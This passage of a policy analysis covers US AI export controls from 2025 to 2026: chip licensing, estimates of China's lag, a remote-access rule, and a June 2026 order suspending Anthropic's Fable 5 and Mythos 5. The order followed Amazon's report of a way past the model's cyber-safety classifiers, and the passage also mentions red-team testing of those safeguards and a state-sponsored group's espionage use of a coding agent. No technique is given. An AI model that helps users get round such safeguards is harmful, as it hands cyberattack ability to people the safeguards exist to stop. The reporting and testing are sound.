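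Two senators came closest to calling for the weight control's return. On 31 July 2025 Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to bring back some provisions of the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). They agreed that the rule had been too complicated. But they wanted a replacement that kept most AI infrastructure in the United States and imposed "strong, robust security requirements on overseas facilities", the Senate Banking Committee (2025) reported. Such requirements would have protected weights stored abroad, much like the conditions of the AIA exception, but would not have required a licence to send the weights there.

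### Eighteen months on the books

BIS could stop enforcing the rule with a press release, but it could not rescind the rule that way. In the web version of the release, BIS wrote that it "announced" a rescission, and in a PDF version dated a day earlier, that it "initiated" one. The difference mattered when Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement.

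The result was GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued on 12 May. GAO accepted the Commerce Department's position that the announcement only began the process of rescinding the rule, which remained in the *Code of Federal Regulations*. It also found that, a year after starting the process, the department had taken none of the steps needed to finish it.

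The department regarded the order not to enforce the rule as ordinary discretion, like a prosecutor's choice of which cases to pursue. GAO disagreed, because the department had set aside the licence requirements for everyone, indefinitely, and had claimed a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". GAO therefore concluded that the order was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. The department had not sent this one. GAO cannot force an agency to act on its decisions, and BIS carried on as before.

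Companies still faced a small legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the government has five years to bring a case for an export violation. If a developer sent controlled weights to a Brazilian customer in June 2025 without a licence, officials could in theory pursue it until June 2030, during the next president's term. The customer might be exposed too, because the regulations forbid people to deal in an item they know was exported illegally. A company could reply that it had relied on the government's announcement, but Pillsbury still advised exporters of chips and weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

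It was also unclear whether BIS would rescind the whole rule. BIS wrote in its spring 2025 regulatory agenda that it intended to rescind "portions" of the changes, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The weight control could have been among the parts it kept.

BIS sent a possible replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. It concerned chips, and press reports compared it to the diffusion rule. In early March the Commerce Department denied that it was bringing back the old rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The department withdrew the draft about a week later. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), the draft would have required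 American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world.

In June 2026 the government decided to restrict two specific models, but it used a separate order to Anthropic rather than the dormant weight control. That control would have been little use, because BIS had deliberately excluded remote access to models from it.

### Deletion in November 2026

BIS removed the weight control in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that mainly restricts chips and the data centres that rent them to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), global attention was then on the diversion of chips to China, and observers expected Congress to scrutinise the administration closely. These pressures, which had nothing to do with weights, help explain why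 BIS acted that month.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists what BIS deleted. BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the entry for closed weights on the Commerce Control List. It also deleted the foreign direct product rule for weights, so training a large model on Nvidia chips no longer brought a French company's model under American law. Finally, it removed the AIA exception, along with the exception's security conditions for storing weights abroad. BIS can still restrict particular weights by letter, or because the recipient intends a prohibited use.

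In its summary of the rule, BIS explained these deletions only as formally completing what it had announced in May 2025. It did not claim that advanced models had proved less dangerous than the Biden administration feared. In the same document, it justified the new chip controls by warning that such models could help develop weapons of mass destruction and support coordinated cyber-espionage.

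## Chip controls matched to estimates of China's lag, 2025 and 2026

While the weight control went unenforced, the Trump administration kept changing its policy on chips. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a licence, but that summer it agreed to allow sales. In December it also agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200. In November 2026 it restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. People on all sides cited China's lag in their arguments, but some meant its lag in AI models, which most estimates put at months, while others meant its lag in chips, where China could be fairly close in quality and still far behind in quantity.

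### The H20, April to August 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed of communication with other chips. Nvidia disclosed this to investors and said officials were concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS published no general rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes the measure as restrictions on certain companies' AI chips, and outsiders know its terms mainly from those companies' filings.

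Officials published no estimate of China's position with this decision, but the terms show that they had come to worry about memory speed. The H20 fell below the 2023 thresholds because it had little arithmetic power, but it could read its memory faster than an H100. A chip running a model has to reread the model's weights from memory for each new token, so memory speed often limits how quickly the model can answer. Reasoning models generate many tokens before they answer, which made the H20 more useful than its TPP suggested. In late January, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had urged the White House to consider restricting the H20. R1 may therefore have prompted the control, though the government's stated reason was the one it had used for supercomputers since 2022.

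In June, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told a conference that China was perhaps three to six months behind. The White House later told Reuters that he had meant AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. That same week, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them in 2025. He added that China was catching up quickly.

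On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences for the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC the next day that China was quite capable of building its own chips, and that the United States should stay a step ahead of what China could build so that Chinese companies kept buying American chips. This closely resembled the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected in 2022.

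Lutnick also said that the sales were part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, whose export China had restricted in April. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. No public evidence suggests that officials thought China's chips had improved much between April and July. The trade negotiations changed a good deal in those months, so they explain the timing better.

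### How far behind Chinese models were

Sacks gave no method for his figure of three to six months. Epoch AI, which published its method, estimated a longer lag. It combines many benchmark results into one index, then measures how long each leading Chinese model took to match a score that an American model had already reached. In January 2026 it reported an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

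CAISI ran its own tests in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and it solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Lutnick announced the results and said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025.

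In July 2026, British and American testers measured a narrower skill, carrying out cyberattacks, and found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models.

| Estimate | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | June 2025 | None published | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI on DeepSeek | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks | American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | Index of many benchmarks since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
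| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Benchmarks in five fields, some of them unpublished | About 8 months |
| CAISI and the British institute on Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Simulated attack of 32 steps | 17 steps against 28.5 |

These figures are closer than they seem. Seven and eight months are practically the same, and Sacks's range overlaps the lower end of Epoch's. Most of the remaining difference comes from the choice of test. A model tends to look closer to the frontier on popular public benchmarks, which its developer can train it for, than on tests that were not part of its training. DeepSeek's own published scores put V4 nearer to the latest American models than CAISI's results did.

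The same gap in scores can also mean different lengths of time. A model five points behind the best American model is six months behind if the best American score rises by 10 points a year, but three months behind if it rises by 20. The Kimi K3 results cannot be converted into months without the date when an American model first completed 17 steps.

All of these estimates leave out unreleased models. If an American company runs a better model internally for months before releasing it, the real gap is larger than the measured one. Chinese companies may do the same, although they have tended to release their best models quickly.

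### How many chips Huawei could make

Estimates of Huawei's output differ far more widely than estimates of the gap between models. Kessler's figure of at most 200,000 chips in 2025 was the lowest. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Huawei would ship about 800,000 that year. Bloomberg reported the same month that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. In December, officials thought Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026, according to a person who described the White House's deliberations to Bloomberg.

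The 910C reportedly performs 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 780 × 16 = 12,480, or 79 per cent of an H100's 15,832. To compare Huawei's chip counts with Nvidia's, the table treats every Huawei chip as a 910C. This overstates the computing power of the chips in the SemiAnalysis count, which includes weaker models. The table also counts "a few million" as two million.

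| Source | Chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | 200,000 in 2025 | 158,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 800,000 in 2025 | 630,000 |
| Bloomberg on Huawei's plans, September 2025 | 600,000 in 2026 | 470,000 |
| Officials, December 2025 | 2 million in 2026 | 1.6 million |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. A 910C contains two dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), so a million good dies are enough for only half a million chips. Huawei also had a stockpile of dies that estimates of Chinese factory output leave out. CSIS estimated that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million dies for Huawei through intermediaries. Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory, which China was only beginning to make, and SemiAnalysis expected the supply of memory to limit production more than the supply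 of dies.

Kessler was describing capacity in 2025 and the officials in December were forecasting 2026, so both could have been right if Huawei had expanded tenfold in a year, which would have been very fast for a company short of memory. The audiences were also different. Kessler was answering members of Congress who wanted to know whether the controls were working, and a low number would reassure them. The higher figure came from a person explaining why it was safe to sell Huawei's customers a better chip.

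### The H200 and the policy of January 2026

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20 (15,832 versus 2,368). Bloomberg's source said officials considered this acceptable because Huawei already sold systems of similar performance. The source also said American customers would keep a lead of about 18 months because only they could buy Nvidia's newest chips.

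The system they had in mind was Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of the company's 910C chips into one machine. According to SemiAnalysis, it performs about 300 quadrillion operations per second, against 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's best machine of the time. But Nvidia's machine had only 72 chips, each more than three times as fast as a 910C, and used about a quarter as much electricity. The comparison supports the claim that Huawei could build a powerful system. It provides little evidence of how many Huawei could supply, and each one requires 384 scarce chips.

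The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a regulation five weeks later. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, so BIS seems to have set the limit just above that chip, much as it set the 2022 limit just below the A100.

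To qualify, an exporter has to certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their orders because of the sale;
- manufacturing capacity needed for similar or better chips for American users will not go to China instead;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the quantity shipped to users in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers to keep out prohibited remote users;
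- an independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before export.

The exporter also has to list remote users that are based in China or seven other countries, or owned by companies based there. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from anywhere but the United States, and for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* notes that they would presumably then incur a 25 per cent import tariff, which took effect on the same day as the policy. The tariff gave Trump his 25 per cent as a tax on imports, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

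BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This aim is much looser than Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead, and looser even than staying two generations ahead. The preamble contains no estimate of China's current capabilities, Huawei's production or the gap between US and Chinese models. The volume cap doesn't depend on such an estimate, because it is based on American purchases. If Americans buy 600,000 H200s, Nvidia may apply to send China 300,000, however many chips Huawei can make.

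### What actually shipped

SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024, according to Reuters. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped them. At the reported price of $12,000 to $15,000 per chip, that is roughly 310,000 to 380,000 chips.

The government's reversal brought back very little of this trade. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025, or around 4,000 chips at the same prices, partly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. The H200 decision was the most disputed of the three. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that Washington had approved small amounts of the chip for Chinese customers but that it had not yet earned any revenue from them. In May, five months after the decision, Reuters reported that Washington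 had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 and that none had received any.

Chinese companies also obtained chips that do not appear in these figures. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Other chips were sold openly to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that such sales needed a licence, and a spokesperson told Quartz that the requirement had existed since 2023 (Tolomia, 2026). But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* traced the loophole to the May 2025 announcement that BIS would not enforce the diffusion rule, and found that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the following year. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using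 chips they already had.

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as direct sales to China fell. Chinese companies could also rent chips in those countries' data centres, apparently legally, because BIS had not clearly restricted rental.

### Twelve million TPP

BIS closed most of this route with the November 2026 rule. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in question. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

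12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold, and the 758th takes the total to 12,000,656 TPP. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough to exceed it. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a similar figure of about 330. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) The diffusion rule had let a company export 26.9 million TPP to each customer every year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold.

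The limit applies to the data centre's total for all companies from these countries, so renting 500 H100s to one Chinese firm and 300 to another exceeds it. BIS also adds together "linked" data centres that share work as a single system. A firm that rents 700 chips at each of three unconnected sites appears to stay outside the control, but using all three for one training run could bring them under it.

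A Chinese developer with 758 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, assuming 400 trillion per chip. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold of the old control on model weights, would take more than ten years. DeepSeek-V3 took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which the same chips could complete in about 126 days. The trigger is therefore low enough to stop a company from training a frontier model through sheer computing power on rented chips, but it would still allow a model trained with as much computation as DeepSeek-V3.

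According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the rule applies even when a data centre's direct customer is from a friendly country, if the supplier knows that this customer is training models for a Chinese company or providing them to one. If a data centre refuses to share information about its customers, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use. Data centres that already provide this much computing power have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will review applications case by case.

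BIS made an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the preamble seems to contradict this exception by giving operators that serve such systems 90 days before they need a licence. A larger gap is that, as the National Law Review notes, a Chinese company can still rent chips in US data centres without triggering the rule, because those chips have not left the country.

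BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a higher risk of diversion there. It exempted recipients headquartered in the United States if the exporter files monthly reports. The United Arab Emirates faces a separate licence requirement, according to Holland & Knight.

The January policy on the H200 remains in force, so a Chinese company can ask a supplier to seek permission to provide thousands of H200s in Shanghai. Under the November rule, a supplier also needs permission to equip a data centre in Malaysia that will rent 758 H200s to the same company.

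### Who wrote the rule, and whether BIS could make it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) distanced itself from the rule in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called this unprecedented and a possible sign that coordination between departments had broken down, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips*, which relays the *South China Morning Post*. Kessler's name was still on the document.

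The departments had been arguing about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that officials suspected of diverting chips to China. According to UA.News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State Department, Pentagon and trade representative's office had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and Trump said that Lutnick might have delayed the decision to avoid escalation with China. If Trump was right, the control was delayed because of concern about China's reaction, not because of a disagreement about how advanced China was.

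Jensen Huang then resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule came out days later. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal, and Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's National Security Council, believed the controversy had driven it. The controversy probably explains the rule's timing but is much less likely to explain its contents, because officials would have struggled to draft 132 pages of technical regulation in a few days, and the idea of restricting remote access was already familiar in Congress.

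Congress's interest also raised a legal problem for BIS, which could be seen as using the rule to give itself a power that Congress had declined to grant. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control access to American technology through the cloud, but the Senate had not passed it by November. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. The rule also departed from BIS's earlier advice to cloud companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export.

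BIS can reply that the rule controls chips, which clearly fall under its authority, rather than the rental itself. The Export Control Reform Act allows it to regulate transfers within a foreign country, which the law defines to include a change in how someone uses an item. If a Malaysian data centre imports chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, the use has changed even though the chips have not moved. This argument is reasonable for hardware exported after the rule took effect, but harder to apply to a data centre that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese customer all along. WilmerHale notes that BIS requires a licence in that case without identifying which prohibition the licence would lift.

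BIS has also claimed that part of the control dates from 2023, when its rules already required a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. The National Law Review calls this surprising, because the 2023 text prohibited exports "for an entity" headquartered in China without mentioning remote use. BIS now invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

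BIS attributed the rule to the growth of cloud computing and the need to stop companies from getting around existing limits. This means officials had learned how Chinese companies were obtaining computing power, as they had before the 2023 revision. The press release contains no estimate of China's position.

### The same estimate on both sides

The belief that China was close behind could support either selling it chips or refusing to. To those who favored sales, it meant that refusing would achieve little. If Huawei can supply chips nearly as good as Nvidia's H200, Chinese developers will train their models anyway. Nvidia will lose the revenue that pays for its next generation of chips, and Huawei will gain customers whose complaints help it improve. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to Huawei's takes months of work. A developer that has switched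 has little reason to return, so if the US cuts off supply, it may permanently lose its influence over that developer.

The weak point in the case for selling H200s is the assumption that American chips would replace Huawei's. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, each H200 adds to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. In June 2025 Kessler expected most or all of Huawei's output to go to companies inside China, which suggests that supply was the limit. On his figures, 300,000 H200s would give China almost twice as much computing power as Huawei's entire production for the year. If Huawei could make two million chips, the same H200s would provide less than a fifth as much computing power as its production, and the case for selling would be considerably stronger. The dispute over Huawei's output therefore mattered more to this decision than the gap between American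 and Chinese models did.

Opponents of sales concluded instead that computing power was the main thing still holding Chinese laboratories back, since they had already shown that they had the talent and the methods. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025 DeepSeek's paper on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to its having been trained with less computation than the leading closed models. DeepSeek's own account is stronger evidence than a rival's opinion, although a company also has an incentive to blame a shortage for its shortcomings. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule on these grounds in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that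 it would help to protect "America's lead in the AI race".

A rough calculation shows why even modest chip sales could matter. Training compute for frontier models grows four- to fivefold per year, so it doubles about every five or six months. A Chinese developer that doubled the compute behind its next model would gain, from scale alone, what its American competitors gained in that time, which is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch measured. The calculation assumes that the developer would use the new chips for training, and it leaves out better algorithms and data. The size of the lag also weakens the case for refusing sales somewhat, because it was still only seven months after three years of chip controls, though it might have been shorter without them.

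To choose between the two policies, officials needed to know how selling more or fewer chips to China would change the lag. The published estimates cover the current lag and don't predict that effect, so people could accept the same estimate without changing their opinions about sales.

There is some evidence that officials chose their claims about China's lag to suit their policies. Lutnick argued in July 2025 that China could build its own chips, and in September that its best-known AI company was far behind. The two statements are compatible, because one was about chips and the other about models, but each suited the policy he was announcing. CAISI is part of his department, but no record connects its measurements to any of the three chip decisions.

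The H200 decision is the most plausible exception. If Bloomberg's source was accurate, officials compared Huawei's machine with Nvidia's, estimated future production, and chose a chip that would preserve a lead of a particular length. They also had reason to revise their views, because Huawei unveiled CloudMatrix in April 2025 and published a three-year plan for better chips in September. But the source was anonymous and was defending a controversial decision that had already been made. Trump had met Xi Jinping at the end of October to settle a trade truce, and Nvidia had been lobbying for sales all year. No official has published the comparison, and BIS included none of it in the policy it issued in January.

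## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted who could use Anthropic's finished Mythos and Fable models, whereas the chip controls had dealt with what Chinese companies could train. The department acted within days of hearing about a weakness in one model's safeguards. It never published its letters to Anthropic. Outsiders know about the order from the company's statements, extracts that journalists obtained, and officials who mostly spoke anonymously.

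### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the restriction. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the developer and the government would select together.

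A May draft had allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added the commerce secretary to the officials the three departments had to consult, a modest role given that Commerce Department staff at CAISI had been testing unreleased models.

Trump specified in one clause that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised a mandatory licence for releasing them, but in another he left every department's existing legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department could therefore still require a licence under an older law, although a developer might easily have read the first clause as an assurance that it would not.

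The 60 days ran until 1 August. When Anthropic launched its models on 9 June, the government had published neither the NSA's threshold nor the procedure, and too little time had passed since the signing for a 30-day review. Several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said officials had still made clear to Anthropic that the launch would be the first test of the new order.

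### The launch, the letter and the shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation with Fable 5 and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error. A user who got past all the classifiers would have had something close to Mythos 5.

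On Friday 12 June, officials telephoned Anthropic. They asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the problem, a source close to the company told Fox Business. One law firm's account on Mondaq instead describes the 90 minutes as the deadline for complying with a later letter.

The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed it. Bloomberg News saw a copy and described it in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, published in The Straits Times. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on technology that a foreign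 military's intelligence services could use, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

American citizens and green card holders could still lawfully use the models inside the United States. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The company later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship data.

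### What officials had been told, and by whom

Amazon researchers had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns about the models with senior officials that week, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

Amazon would not confirm any conversation. However, Anthropic, which had strong reason to dispute the story, confirmed its main point on 30 June when it wrote that the order had come after the government learned of Amazon's report. Techzine's *Amazon warned government about Anthropic models* notes that Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and hosts a large part of its infrastructure. Amazon therefore stood to lose money from a shutdown, so its concern was probably sincere and not malicious, though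 this is little evidence of how dangerous the weakness was.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the report revealed nothing that only a Mythos-level model could do. It said every other model it tested could reproduce the most serious result, including Haiku 4.5, its own small model from the previous year, and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI. If that is correct, the order could not have kept this ability from Chinese users, who already had it in a domestic model.

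Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that had recently passed $900 billion. The demonstration also involved only minor flaws, and a more skilful attacker might have got further using the same weakness. Officials who feared this could have accepted all of Anthropic's results and still wanted Fable 5 offline until somebody had investigated the weakness.

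The government had a more orderly way of learning about such problems. In June 2025, Lutnick had assigned CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Anthropic was one of the five companies that took part. In September 2025, Anthropic described how CAISI and the British AI Security Institute had attacked the safeguards on its earlier models and found weaknesses. The company then fixed the weaknesses, and nobody ordered those models offline.

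Officials had also heard a lot from Anthropic directly. For about ten weeks before the end of June, the company worked with the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the national security agencies as they developed the approach in Trump's order. Before the launch, the American government, the British institute and private firms helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic said no tester had found a way to defeat them across a wide range of tasks. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that on 9 June the head of the British institute's red team said publicly that his group had made "substantial progress" towards one. It is unclear whether this influenced anyone in Washington.

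Officials received different assessments of the same safeguards through these channels. Extensive testing suggested that the safeguards were strong but imperfect. Amazon, a company that officials trusted, warned of one specific failure, and its head took the warning directly to people who could act on it that day. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not say whether they tested the original ones before 12 June. If they did, Lutnick either overruled his own department's experts or did not ask them. If they did not, he imposed the control before having the evidence checked. Either way, a CAISI result does not appear to have led to the order.

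Officials knew before that week that Anthropic had a model with exceptional cyber abilities. The company had been describing those abilities since it gave a preview to its Glasswing partners in the spring, and officials had drafted an executive order with such models in mind. The news from Amazon concerned the barrier that kept the public from using those abilities, and it changed officials' estimate of who could use them.

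### How the government lifted the control

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, three days after the order. On 18 June a bipartisan group of House members wrote to Lutnick demanding his legal justification for the order, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls in Bipartisan Letter*. The department then lifted the restriction in two steps.

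| Lutnick's letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Anthropic's own foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign person | Licence needed for every foreign person | Licence needed for both models |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed partners and their foreign staff | Unchanged | Exempt for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |

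*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding in the second letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, which were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Freeing Mythos 5 first made some sense because the government could vet its few users individually. Oddly, though, a British engineer at Anthropic could once again work with Mythos 5 but, on a literal reading, still needed a licence to use the better-protected Fable 5.

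Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused ordinary programming requests more often. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement. He wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Four weeks earlier, Trump had said that his order did not require the government to approve models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after an absence of just under three weeks.

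Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for future ones, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. He also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reports. Anthropic itself promised government testers expanded early access, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research. The control, which had been imposed because of information about a model, thus gave the government more information about future models.

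Access to Mythos 5 did not return to its earlier terms when the licence requirement ended. Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on which other partners could use the model, and in July only approved American institutions had access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

### The legal grounds

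No published rule covered the case, so Commerce used an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, which Woodward and Rogoyski credit to Thea Kendler and colleagues, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Kendler was the assistant secretary for export administration when BIS wrote the control on model weights.

The first ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). It lets the department control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, including through interim controls, such as by informing a person that a licence is required. This suits an urgent letter. But the provision applies to technologies that officials have identified through a process involving several departments and a public comment period, and no public record shows that they had put these models through it.

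The second was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that an item will be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

The letter went well beyond the weight control of January 2025. That BIS rule covered the weight files but let people use a model through an API, and it exempted a developer's permanent foreign employees. Lutnick treated access as an export. Under this interpretation, a person in Toronto who typed a question to Fable 5 received a controlled item, even though the weights never left Anthropic's servers. The letter also covered a Canadian researcher at Anthropic's San Francisco office, and it made no exception for allies. It named two models instead of setting a threshold that any developer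 could check, as BIS had done with 10^26 operations.

### Whether the letter was lawful

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, that they exist to govern technology like a frontier model with both civilian and military uses, and that Commerce can properly act by private letter. According to Just Security, Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

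The military intelligence regulation also gives the government some support, because it covers diversion as well as direct sales. An agent of a Chinese intelligence service can open an account from Canada, so a control limited to users in China would be easy to avoid. A Chinese state-sponsored group had already used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage in 2025, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department's finding a basis in the public record.

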